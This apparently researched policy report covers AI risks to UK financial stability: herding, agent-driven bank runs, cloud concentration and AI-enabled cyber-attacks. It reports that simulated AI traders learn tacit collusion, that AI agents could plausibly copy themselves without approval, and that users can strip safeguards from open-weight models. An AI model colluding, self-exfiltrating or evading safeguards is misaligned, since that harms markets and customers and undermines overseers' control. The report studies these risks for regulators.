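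Rational herding is not always harmful. If other traders know something, following them can bring the price closer to the asset's true value, and Hansen and Lee say that optimal herding improves market discipline. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a set of slides discussing their paper, Liu separates the common worry into two claims, that AI causes herding and that the herding causes instability. The direction of both effects is uncertain. The motive for herding may not matter for extreme losses, however. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that rational and irrational herding both increase expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases.

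A larger problem is that the experiment tests only one form of herding, in which a trader abandons its own clue to copy others. The committee was worried about trading systems that react alike because they share models and data, which can happen without any copying. Suppose that ten traders have independent clues, each with a 30% chance of being wrong. If they all follow their own clues, the chance that all ten make the same mistake is 0.3 to the power of 10, or about 6 in a million. If all ten get their clue from the same model processing the same news, the chance is 30%. In both cases, every trader would score 100% for following its own clue.

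Hansen and Lee's results are good evidence that language models are less likely than people to follow the crowd, but they are much less reassuring about a market in which most traders rely on one or two models. To study that, a researcher would have to let the models obtain and interpret the information themselves and see how often they reached the same answer.

### Simulations of AI traders

Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology simulated markets in which AI programs traded with one another and learned by trial and error which trades made money. The programs learned to collude without communicating. Each avoided trading aggressively, and together they earned more than they would have in a competitive market.

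The researchers found two ways this could happen. In the first, the programs learn that an aggressive trade moves the price and that the others respond by trading aggressively too, which leaves them all worse off, so they all hold back. In the second, a program tries an aggressive trade, loses money by bad luck and wrongly learns to avoid such trades. If all the programs learn this, the outcome looks like a cartel even though none of them is punishing the others.

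凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, describes a Wharton simulation which also found that programs can arrive at manipulated prices just by repeatedly responding to each other. A supervisor who searched for messages between the firms would find none. Hansen and Lee list collusion among the ways AI could make trading more correlated, though it is a different problem from a crash. Collusion could also leave a market fragile, because programs that have learned to trade cautiously in the same way may all stop supplying liquidity at once.

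The collective behaviour of language models is also hard to predict. *Machine Spirits* (2026) examines them as traders in asset markets and concludes that outcomes can vary so widely that it is hard to know whether a bubble will form. The models could use sophisticated methods to maximise earnings, which the paper warns could also make prices more volatile. If the same set-up can produce either a calm market or a bubble, one calm simulation is weak evidence that the market is safe. A regulator would need many runs with different models and instructions, which would help estimate how often problems occur but not predict whether one will.

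The Bank has begun work of this kind through Project Logos. The project is building a simulated market in which some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others are language models. Comparing their decisions under controlled conditions should show how the language models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints. The partners also want to know which conditions make the managers' decisions more alike, which would address the gap in the herding experiments. BIS's slide summary, *Project Logos*, also lists the effects of stress and possible interventions among the subjects to study.

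In June 2026, the BIS described the project as ongoing and had published no results on its project page. The project covers only part of the problem, because it studies how to choose a portfolio. A market maker that changes its prices many times a second faces different decisions from a manager who decides how much to hold in bonds, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in her April letter to the committee that the simulation work could explore how to include public policy aims in an agent's objective. An agent might, for example, accept a slightly lower profit to avoid selling into a collapsing market. A firm would have little reason to do this alone, because it would give up some profit while its competitors shared the benefit. Regulators would probably have to require it of all firms.

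Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of a kill switch for a whole market in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank conference on 30 June. The switch would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She compared it to a circuit breaker, which pauses trading on a stock exchange after a sharp price move. A pause gives people time to check the news and find buyers. A kill switch would be harder to arrange for gilts, which investors mostly trade directly with banks instead of on an exchange. It could also trap a fund that needed to sell to meet a margin call.

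### Where AI is trading now

Most of this concerns a future market. In June, Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com). In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) found that human traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. Traders have a personal stake in that forecast, but it agrees with the plans firms reported in the Bank and FCA's 2026 survey.

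However, a ban on autonomous trading does not remove the risk of herding. If analysts at twenty funds ask the same language model about the same company and follow its advice, the funds will make similar trades even though a person approves each one. Most firms that completed the full survey already used agents to support human decisions. Human approval slows trading, and some people will reject the advice, so this form of herding is more likely to build up similar positions over months than to cause a crash within minutes. But similar positions are the first step towards a crash, and counting autonomous trading agents would not reveal them.

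### The FPC's assessment of agents in markets and payments

The FPC's view of current risk changed little between late 2025 and late 2026. In April 2026, Breeden told the committee that firms had not yet adopted generative AI or agents in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". The FPC had asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The AI Consortium, a group of outside experts set up by the two regulators, was also studying how AI could make trouble spread faster through markets.

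In November the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The FPC called for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority and independence, and warned that many agents responding to similar information could amplify market moves even if each one worked as intended. This is close to Hall's first danger, and it limits what firms' own checks can achieve, because a firm can confirm that its own agent does what it wants but cannot see what competitors' agents will do in the same situation.

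The Bank of England added in its November report that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents. This part of the FPC's concern is therefore no longer based only on thought experiments, although the report's summary does not say that any of the incidents involved trading.

The FPC extended the argument from markets to bank deposits. Suppose a million savers each have an agent with access to their accounts and an instruction to keep their money wherever it is safest and earns the most. A rumour about one bank, or a slightly better rate at another, could lead many of the agents to move money within minutes. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so a bank losing deposits this way would have to borrow or sell assets, perhaps at a loss. People can already move money quickly with their phones. In March 2023,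 customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed the next. Agents could also act while their owners slept, including for ordinary households that now rarely move their savings.

Deposit insurance would only partly reduce this danger. It gives savers with modest balances little reason to run from a weak bank, but an agent looking for the best rate may move insured money anyway. Banks could also find their funding less reliable in normal times, because they count on many customers being slow to switch.

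People still approve most such transactions. Breeden said in June that consumers and merchants mainly used agents for recommendations and made the payment themselves, but that technology and payment companies were working to automate the payment too. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. Such limits would slow a run, but they also make it harder for customers to get a better deal.

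The FPC also found that it is not settled who is liable, and who compensates the customer, when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Before anyone can settle that, firms need to be able to establish which system started a payment, for whom, and with what authority. A bank that was losing deposits quickly would need the same information to tell whether thousands of customers had decided to leave or a single fault in a popular agent was moving their money. It could reassure worried customers, but it would have to block a faulty agent's access or get the supplier to fix it.

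## Reliance on a few cloud and AI suppliers

Financial firms increasingly rent computing power, storage and software from cloud providers, which run large data centres for many customers. A bank that runs an AI agent on rented computers can block the agent if it is faulty, but cannot repair the computers if they fail. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* warns that one such supplier could be a single point of failure for many firms. The committee's third recommendation addressed this risk.

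### How one fault reaches many firms

Customers of a cloud provider share its software as well as its buildings. Their programs use the same directories to find one another, the same systems to check passwords and the same tools to move work between machines. A provider can protect a bank's records from a fire by keeping copies in several data centres, but the copies are little use if they all depend on the same piece of software and it fails.

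Some of this dependence is hard to see. Suppose three banks buy customer-service chatbots from three different software companies, all of which build on the same foundation model. No bank has a contract with the model's developer, and each could truthfully tell its regulator that it uses a different supplier from the other two, but a fault in the model would stop all three chatbots.

AI adds to the concentration because firms tend to buy it along with other services. Tom Mutton of the Bank told MPs in October 2025, according to the Treasury Committee transcript, that AI models were hard to separate from cloud services and data, and that "they tend to come as a package". Large models need specialised chips that few banks own, so another company usually has to run them. A model is also more useful when it can read the bank's own records. If a cloud provider already holds those records, using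 a model from the same provider avoids sending confidential data to another company. Moving the records and the programs built around them could later take years, although replacing the model itself may be fairly easy.

Mutton expected these markets to stay concentrated because the biggest suppliers attract the most customers and end up with nearly all the business. He thought this was why the Bank had wanted powers over the suppliers themselves.

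### How concentrated the suppliers are

Jonathan Hall of the FPC gave the committee figures from the regulators' AI surveys. In 2024 the three largest cloud suppliers had a combined share of almost 75%, slightly less than in 2022. The top three data suppliers had about 30%, slightly more than in 2022, and the top three model suppliers had 45%, almost double the 2022 figure. Hall expected these shares to rise.

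At the same hearing, the MP Bobby Dean said that 90% of UK banks relied on AI from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and his fellow MP John Glen put the three companies' combined share of the cloud market at 60% to 65%. These figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. A bank that uses Microsoft's AI only to summarise meetings could count towards the 90%. None of the figures measures how much of a bank's vital work would stop if one supplier failed, which matters more for financial stability.

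The 2026 survey comes a little closer to that. Third-party AI accounted for 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, according to Wraight's article on the survey. This figure covers outside suppliers of every size, so it does not update Hall's shares for the top three. But it shows that firms rely on suppliers for more than minor office tools. Firms rated few systems as highly material, however, so the highly material systems with third-party AI made up only about 4% of all the systems they reported.

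### A choice that suits each bank

Hall told the Treasury Committee that firms often choose what is "privately optimal" even when something else would be better for the whole system. This can happen when banks choose a cloud provider. Suppose ten banks each run their own data centre, and each centre fails on one day in 100. A large cloud provider fails on only one day in 1,000. All failures are independent and last a day.

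| Arrangement | Each bank is down | Five or more banks are down together | All ten are down together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate data centres | 1 day in 100 | About once in 100,000 years | Practically never |
| One shared supplier | 1 day in 1,000 | About once in 3 years | About once in 3 years |
| Two suppliers, five banks with each | 1 day in 1,000 | About once in 16 months | About once in 2,700 years |
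| Two suppliers, every bank able to switch between them | 1 day in 1,000,000 | About once in 2,700 years | About once in 2,700 years |

A bank that moves from its own data centre to the shared supplier cuts its outages by 90%, so its directors have good reason to move. But once all ten banks have moved, they all go offline at the same time about once every three years.

Customers still lose far fewer days of service overall than they did with separate data centres. But an outage is more disruptive when it stops all ten banks at once. If only one bank stops, its customers can pay with another bank's card, and the other banks can keep making payments to one another.

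Dividing the banks between two suppliers makes a complete outage very unlikely, but half the banks go down about every 16 months. The last arrangement is the safest for each bank and for the group, but it is expensive because every bank must keep two sets of systems ready. Its safety also depends on the suppliers failing independently. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, and a bank with two cloud providers could have had the same software on both.

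Cloud providers are plausibly more reliable than banks' in-house systems. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told MPs that financial firms choose it to improve their security and resilience, according to Vixio's *MPs Press UK Treasury On Delays To Critical Third Parties Regime* (2025). Banks' own record is unimpressive. In March 2025 the committee published figures from nine large banks and building societies showing at least 803 hours of outages in about two years, though suppliers caused some of these. Even if each firm has fewer outages with AWS, many firms could still have one on the same day, which was the committee's concern.

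### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

Five days after Hall and Mutton gave evidence, AWS had a major outage. It began at about 8 a.m. UK time on Monday 20 October, when errors and delays increased at a site in Northern Virginia, according to NPR's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025).

AWS's early updates pointed to DynamoDB, a database service, according to News First's *Widespread Internet Outage Hits Sites Using AWS* (2025). The next day a government minister, Lord Leong, told the House of Lords that AWS had attributed the initial fault to its domain name system (DNS) configuration, with some wider complications, and that there was no evidence of malicious activity (Parallel Parliament, *Amazon Web Services Debate*, 2025). DNS is a directory that turns a service's name into a computer's numerical address. If an entry is wrong or missing, programs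 cannot find the service, even if it is working. City AM describes the trigger as a failure in automation systems, which is compatible with Leong's account because cloud providers use software to keep these directories up to date.

The fault affected 64 of AWS's internal services, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). Some of AWS's global features relied on the Virginia site, so a customer that kept its data in Europe could still lose part of its service.

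According to the timeline in TechCentral.ie's *AWS outage disrupts thousands of websites, apps, services*, AWS had fully mitigated the original fault by about 11:35 a.m. UK time, around three and a half hours after the trouble started. The after-effects lasted much longer, and Leong said that AWS had restored all its services that evening (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A bank that could do nothing until AWS had fully recovered would have had little or no time left to meet the FPC's end-of-day tolerance for payments.

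Gerace (2025), in *UK govt pressed on safeguards for financial firms after Amazon server outage*, reports that the Amazon outage disrupted more than 1,000 companies worldwide, including Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, three brands of one company, Lloyds Banking Group. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also had problems. According to the Treasury Committee transcript, Dean told a hearing two weeks later that the outage had also affected services at HMRC, the UK's tax authority. The outage inconvenienced many customers but did not endanger the financial system, so it is better evidence of how a fault spreads than of how much damage a supplier could do.

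Hillier wrote to Lucy Rigby, then Economic Secretary to the Treasury, the same day. She asked why HM Treasury had not designated AWS or any other large technology company as a critical third party, and whether it was concerned that important UK systems relied on computers overseas. She also asked what the government would do to review the incident and prevent another. AWS had told the committee on 9 October that it expected to be designated.

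### Using more than one supplier

Jessica Rusu of the FCA told the committee that a single supplier might be cheaper but that, in her experience of running a firm's technology, "it is better to have a diversified portfolio". Glen doubted that large companies could move easily, because they buy a whole set of services from one provider under long contracts. Both points are reasonable. A firm building a new system can design it for two suppliers from the start, but a bank with thousands of programs already on one cloud would have to rewrite and retest many of them.

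Form3, a British company that processes payments for banks, shows that the first approach can work. It runs its services on several clouds at once, so one can fail without stopping payments. Many firms instead keep a backup that they start only when they need it. Hall said such a backup has to be ready and able to handle the full workload, and that pen and paper would not be enough. Even a good backup could struggle if every bank switched to the same one in the same hour.

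The week after the AWS failure, Microsoft's cloud and office software also went down, and PublicTechnology lists NatWest among the organisations reportedly affected. A bank able to run on either company's cloud could have kept working through both outages. The second outage would still have disrupted a bank that had moved everything to Microsoft in response to the first.

Dean also worried that the main suppliers were all American and that a US president might use them to apply political pressure. Mutton replied that a supplier's importance to the UK mattered more than its location. That is fair for technical faults, which can happen anywhere, but it is a weaker answer to Dean's concern because a second American supplier gives no protection against an order from the US government. When Glen asked whether the UK could realistically develop its own alternative, Rusu said she did not know that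 she had an answer.

### The critical third parties regime

The Bank has monitored suppliers closely since 2017, and in 2021 the FPC concluded that they were a material issue for UK financial stability. This led to the critical third parties regime. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave the authorities their powers under the regime, and the regulators published the detailed rules in November 2024. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply to a supplier only after HM Treasury designates it.

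Designation takes about six months and usually begins with a recommendation from the regulators. Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* explains that if HM Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the supplier, which starts a three-month period in which the supplier can argue its case. HM Treasury also has to consult the regulators. It can act to protect confidence in the financial system as well as its stability. If it decides to designate the supplier, it tells the supplier which services the regime will cover and lays regulations before Parliament.

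At a Treasury Committee hearing on 4 November 2025, James Fairburn, a Treasury official, told MPs that the ministry could not start this process without a recommendation. Hillier replied that nothing in the Act prevented it, and Fairburn said he would have to check, according to the transcript. Hillier was right, as the Bank's page on the regime states that HM Treasury can designate a supplier without a recommendation. The ministry therefore could not blame the regulators for all of the delay.

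A designated supplier must identify and manage the risks to the services it provides to the financial sector, and keep the regulators and its customers informed, especially during a major incident. According to Claims Journal (2024), suppliers must also document how they manage risks, and the regulators can ask for the kind of in-depth review that they already require of financial firms. The regulators can make and enforce further rules for these suppliers. Rigby said the regulators could also impose conditions on a service or criticise a supplier publicly.

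The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that designation is not the same as authorisation, the licence that a bank needs to operate. The regulators oversee only the resilience of the services that a supplier provides to financial firms, and those firms stay responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures. Leaving this responsibility with firms makes sense for decisions they control, such as whether to keep a backup. But a small building society has little chance of persuading Amazon to change how it runs a data centre in Virginia, and three regulators acting for the whole sector have a better chance.

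### From no designations to nine

At the November 2025 hearing, Rigby confirmed that HM Treasury had not designated anyone and said she suspected it would do so within a year. In its January report, the committee wrote that "it is not clear to us why HM Treasury has been so slow" (quoted in Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks*, 2026) and set the deadline of the end of 2026.

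In a reply the committee published on 16 April, HM Treasury said it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions during the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). It named no companies. Computer Weekly reports that Hillier said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia" of the Treasury, although she thought the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent".

The Treasury designated the first critical third parties on 10 July 2026, and the designations took effect three days later. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle, each through a British or European subsidiary. A second group followed on 17 November. Wraight's (2026) *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* lists BlackRock, whose Aladdin software many investors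 use to manage their holdings; the data company Bloomberg; and Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which process payments or trades. By early December, nine companies had been designated.

HM Treasury therefore met the deadline for cloud providers more than five months early. The committee's influence on this is less clear, because Rigby had already predicted designations by November 2026 before the report came out. If the July designations took the usual six months, the formal process began around January, when the committee reported.

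The designations only partly meet the committee's request to include AI providers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell AI models through their clouds, but the regime covers only the services that count as systemic, and HM Treasury's July announcement does not mention AI. None of the nine designated companies is mainly an AI model developer like OpenAI or Anthropic. Hillier welcomed the July designations and said there might "come a time" when the government needed to consider specific AI firms, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). Her position is softer than the January report's, which suggests that she did not regard the absence of AI developers as a breach of the deadline.

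There is a reasonable case for waiting, because HM Treasury wants to designate only a small number of suppliers, and an afternoon's chatbot outage does much less harm than a payment system outage of the same length. That case weakens as firms use the same few models for more important work. The Mills Review, an independent study for the FCA, expects much of the critical infrastructure of financial services to run on AI by 2030. Designation takes six months, and the first four designations took far longer to arrive, so the authorities would need to start well before a model became critical.

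### What oversight can change

Designation does not reduce concentration, because the same banks depend on AWS as before July. In the example of the ten banks, oversight might reduce shared outages from one every three years to one every ten, or help the supplier recover in two hours instead of a day, but each outage would still affect all ten banks at once.

Designation could even add to the concentration if firms treated it as a mark of quality and moved to the designated suppliers. HM Treasury seems to have foreseen this. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) quotes the July letter in which the Treasury told the committee that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services. A bank's purchasing department may still find it easier to defend choosing a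 company that three regulators oversee.

But the alternatives are not obviously better. If regulators limited how many banks could use one provider, some banks would have to move to a less reliable service, and their customers would probably suffer more outages. Requiring every bank to run everything on two clouds would be safer but very costly. Requiring this only for payments and a few other services vital to the financial system would cost less and still protect them.

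The regulators also need to know who depends on whom. The EU designated 19 technology suppliers under its own law in November 2025, before the UK had designated any. From 18 March 2027, new UK rules will require firms to report more about their suppliers and about serious incidents. HSF Kramer notes that the reports should help the regulators decide which companies to recommend for designation next. The reports will reveal a case like that of the three chatbots only if firms have to look far enough down the chain of suppliers.

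## Cyber-attacks made easier by AI

The committee listed cyber-attacks made easier by AI, which can disable a bank or a supplier, as one of three risks to financial stability. In the year after the regulators testified, the evidence on this risk changed more than the evidence on the other two.

### How an attack spreads beyond one firm

Most cyber-attacks on financial firms do not threaten the financial system. In November 2026 the French lender Crédit Mutuel Arkéa said hackers had stolen about €100 million, according to Seers's *UK finance sector cyber incidents hit second-highest level in five years* (2026). A loss of that kind comes out of the bank's capital and hardly affects other banks. Capital helps much less against an attack that stops payments or damages records.

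If a large bank cannot send payments for a day, employers who bank there cannot pay wages, and other banks do not receive money they had planned to use for their own payments. Damaged records are worse, because a deposit is an entry in a bank's database, and a bank whose entries attackers have altered may not know how much it owes to whom. Its latest backup may contain the same false entries, so staff would have to find the last clean copy and rebuild every transaction since then. The bank might have to stay closed while they did it.

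Many other firms will then disconnect from the affected bank to protect themselves. The Bank of England's 2024 cyber stress test found that this can also cut off workarounds. Customers of other banks cannot tell which banks the attackers have reached, and if enough of them withdraw money as a precaution, a healthy bank can run short of cash.

If 50 firms run the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can try to exploit it at all 50. If several banks are hit at once, customers cannot simply turn to another bank, as in a cloud outage, and the software's supplier may be unable to help all its clients in the same week. An attacker can also time the attack for a market crash, whereas a technical fault is no more likely then than on a quiet day.

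Attacks outside finance matter too, because a company that cannot trade may be unable to repay its loans. The Independent's *Cyber attacks among biggest risks to financial stability, Bank chief warns* (2025) cites the 2025 attacks on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and the retailer Marks & Spencer. In a Bank of England survey of financial firms in the first half of 2026, before developers announced the newest AI models, 82% of respondents put cyber-attack among their top five risks to the UK financial system.

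### What AI changes

All large programs contain flaws that their makers have not noticed. When someone finds one, the maker writes a correction, called a patch, and every organisation that uses the program has to install it. Until an organisation does so, an attacker may be able to use the flaw to get into its systems.

AI can find such flaws faster and in greater numbers, and it reduces the money and skill an attacker needs. On 19 November 2026 the Bank, the PRA and the FCA told firms that advanced AI could let attackers exploit a flaw within hours or days rather than weeks or months, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have* (2026).

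A hypothetical bank shows the effect on defenders. At first it has 100 flaws to fix each month and fixes each one before attackers work out how to exploit it. AI then quadruples the number of known flaws and cuts the time attackers need to two days. The bank hires enough staff to fix the extra flaws, but each fix still takes as long as before. Later it speeds up, but its staff test each patch less thoroughly and make twice as many mistakes.

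| | Before | Attackers use AI | The bank speeds up too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws to fix each month | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Days attackers need to exploit a flaw | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Days the bank needs to fix it | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Flaws open to attack on a typical day | 0 | 240 | 40 |
| Patches that cause an outage | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 250 |
| Outages the bank causes itself each year | 2 or 3 | about 10 | about 19 |

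Patching faster closes most of the gap that attackers could use, but it nearly doubles the outages the bank causes itself. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 was an accident of this type. In its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the FPC said that the financial system would have to patch much faster and more often however AI develops, and that this would cause more errors and disruption. AI could therefore make outages more common even if no attacker used it successfully against a bank.

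Fixing a software flaw involves more than writing a patch. A bank has to check that a reported flaw is real, judge how serious it is, find every system that contains it, assign someone to fix it, test the fix and install it without stopping a live service. Old systems slow down every step. The Bank of England also notes that an attacker needs to find only one flaw that a bank has overlooked, while the bank has to deal with all the important ones, including those in its suppliers' software.

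### From October 2025 to Claude Mythos Preview

On 15 October 2025, the MP Dame Harriett Baldwin asked the regulators giving evidence how much AI increased the danger of criminals getting into the system. According to the Treasury Committee transcript, Jessica Rusu of the FCA replied that AI raised the speed, volume and sophistication of attacks, and mentioned deepfakes and phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving access. She said she saw only incremental improvements in security software and patches, and "would not say it is a massive step change".

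Rusu was describing security technology as it stood that day, not predicting that attacks would change little. Tom Mutton of the Bank sounded more concerned, saying that operational and cyber risk were becoming "every bit as important as conventional financial risks". Still, an MP could have left the hearing wrongly expecting gradual change.

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before others exploited them. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch AI was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws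 in practice.

The restriction gave defenders only a little time. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

### How the regulators and the banks reacted

On 15 May, the Bank, the FCA and HM Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models*, 2026). In the statement, available on the FCA's website, they called these models "a step-change in capability". Seven months earlier, Rusu had declined to use almost the same words about security technology. The three bodies said that the models' cyber abilities already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner,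 at greater speed and lower cost.

The statement told firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, replace or protect systems that suppliers no longer support, and prepare to fix large numbers of flaws. It also told them to keep track of the outside software they use, including open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. A note at the end says the authorities did not intend to introduce new expectations, so the statement gave banks that had neglected their old systems a stronger reason to meet existing duties.

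Banks and authorities also worked together through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which met in May to discuss the new models, ran a webinar and issued guidance in June. In July the Bank set up a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The forum includes financial firms with access to advanced models, the regulators, HM Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. Members can share what they learn about threats and about using the models for defence. According to the trade body UK Finance (2026), the Bank's message to UK Finance members in July was about the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, and the risk itself was not new.

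In the Bank and FCA's survey, 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. When asked where awareness of frontier AI had most increased management attention, 64% named handling and patching flaws. But more attention to patching does not necessarily make firms faster at it. In October the FCA warned that firms' existing controls could not keep up with the risks (Hodge, 2026, *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*).

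The regulators followed this in November with draft guidance on cyber resilience, which clarifies how existing rules apply without adding new ones, according to Shepherd's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (2026). Alongside it they published non-binding practices on AI. The regulators want firms to look for weaknesses continuously rather than periodically, starting with internet-facing systems. They also encourage "hot patching", in which a firm installs a fix automatically without interrupting the service.

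In December 2025 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, ranked cyber-attacks among the biggest risks to financial stability. By October 2026 he was saying that AI had been "a very big issue for us in terms of cyber" since the spring, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks across the G20. In August he wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that frontier AI's cyber risk was the "most immediate concern", as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. He urged firms and technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once.

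### Simulated networks and real attacks

Much of the measured evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Two years before the FPC's July report, the best models could complete only short, self-contained cyber tasks. By mid-2026, the newest could carry out multi-stage attacks in controlled tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one difficult software-analysis task in under 11 minutes, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert. Recent models also completed both of AISI's harder simulations, which require taking over a small company network.

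The FPC treated these results cautiously because the simulated networks were undefended. The Bank of England wrote that success against them did not prove that a model could reliably attack a well-defended target in the real world. The joint statement's comparison with a skilled practitioner was less careful, because it may be true of particular tasks but not of a whole attack on a bank.

Large banks have staff and software to detect intruders and cut them off, and AISI's tests do not show how often a model would get past these defences. The research organisation METR concluded in May 2026 that AI agents inside leading developers could plausibly have installed or copied themselves without approval, but not robustly. The Bank of England took this as a sign that the most advanced models still have difficulty working reliably and covertly in real-world conditions.

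The FPC nevertheless warned firms not to assume that these limits would last. No earlier model had completed either of AISI's harder simulations, and AISI gave several reasons why its tests may understate what the best models can do. Models had quickly become better at long chains of reasoning, using tools and recovering from mistakes. These abilities are closely related to the ones they still need to attack a defended target covertly.

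Developers add safeguards to detect and block harmful use, but these are not fully reliable. Some developers also publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, run and alter, and users can often remove their safeguards easily. The FPC cited evidence that such models trail the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months. If that gap holds, by early 2027 anyone could have a model as capable as the best of mid-2026. The Bank plans to include frontier AI in its operational stress test that year.

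According to the Bank of England, the NCSC concluded that frontier AI was already changing the cost, speed and scale of cyber operations. AI was helping criminals find weaknesses and automate parts of an attack. In June the NCSC and its counterparts in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that these abilities were developing over months, not years.

AISI measured what models can do in controlled tests, and the NCSC judged how AI was affecting attackers' work. The Bank's account of these findings does not include a count of AI-assisted attacks on UK banks.

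Incident reports are consistent with a rise in attacks but cannot show how much of it is due to AI. The FCA received 38 reports of cyber incidents in October 2026, according to Colliander's *Cyberattackerna mot banker rusar* (2026). Financial News puts that at 52% above the previous 18-month peak, in May 2025, which implies 25 reports that month. An increase of 13 is small for a regulator that oversees tens of thousands of firms, and one flaw in a widely used program could account for it. October was the second-highest month in five years, and the highest came before the spring of 2025, when AI models were much worse at hacking.

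### AI in defence

The AI abilities that help attackers find software flaws also help defenders fix them. With AI's help, Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually discloses a handful of flaws in an update, but in May 2026 it disclosed 26, most of them found by AI models scanning its code. Once users install a patch, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them, so a few years of intensive repair could leave common software safer than before.

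The difficulty is the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software but had reported only 1,596 of them, about 7%, to its maintainers. Some of the rest will be false alarms, but someone has to check them. Volunteers maintain many of these programs, and banks depend on the maintenance but do not control it.

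Firms that use AI for defence also have to check its results. The regulators warned in their November practices that an advanced model can give different answers when it assesses the same system twice, and that access to such a model "does not automatically create or enhance effective cyber defence". Small firms may struggle most because they have fewer specialists, although many have simpler systems and leave much of the patching to suppliers. The FPC welcomed work by the intelligence agency GCHQ on a national cyber defence system that would use AI. Such a system could spread the cost of protection.

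The NCSC regards established good practice as the most effective near-term defence against AI-assisted attacks, which is a strong reason not to exaggerate the threat. A bank can control access properly, separate its networks and install patches promptly whatever tools the attackers use. However, AI makes prompt patching harder, and even good practice doesn't stop every attack. If it stops 99% of attempts that would otherwise succeed, a tenfold rise in attempts still means ten times as many break-ins.

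### The FPC's three scenarios

In July the FPC said the balance between attackers and defenders would depend on how fast the models improve, how soon criminals get access to them, and how quickly firms adapt. It described three indicative outcomes.

In the best case, major firms and their suppliers fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. However, they have to patch constantly, cause some outages themselves and come to depend on the few companies whose models help with defence. In the middle case, large firms defend themselves well, but problems at a small shared supplier, in a common piece of software, or at a telecoms or energy company still disrupt them. In the worst case, the number of known but unfixed flaws rises sharply, and attackers exploit the same ones at several firms at once. The disruption could then spread through payments, trading and settlement.

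The middle case is especially hard to supervise, because a regulator could inspect every large bank, find good defences and still miss the weak point. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly connects rising cyber threats in the euro area with heavy reliance on a small group of suppliers.

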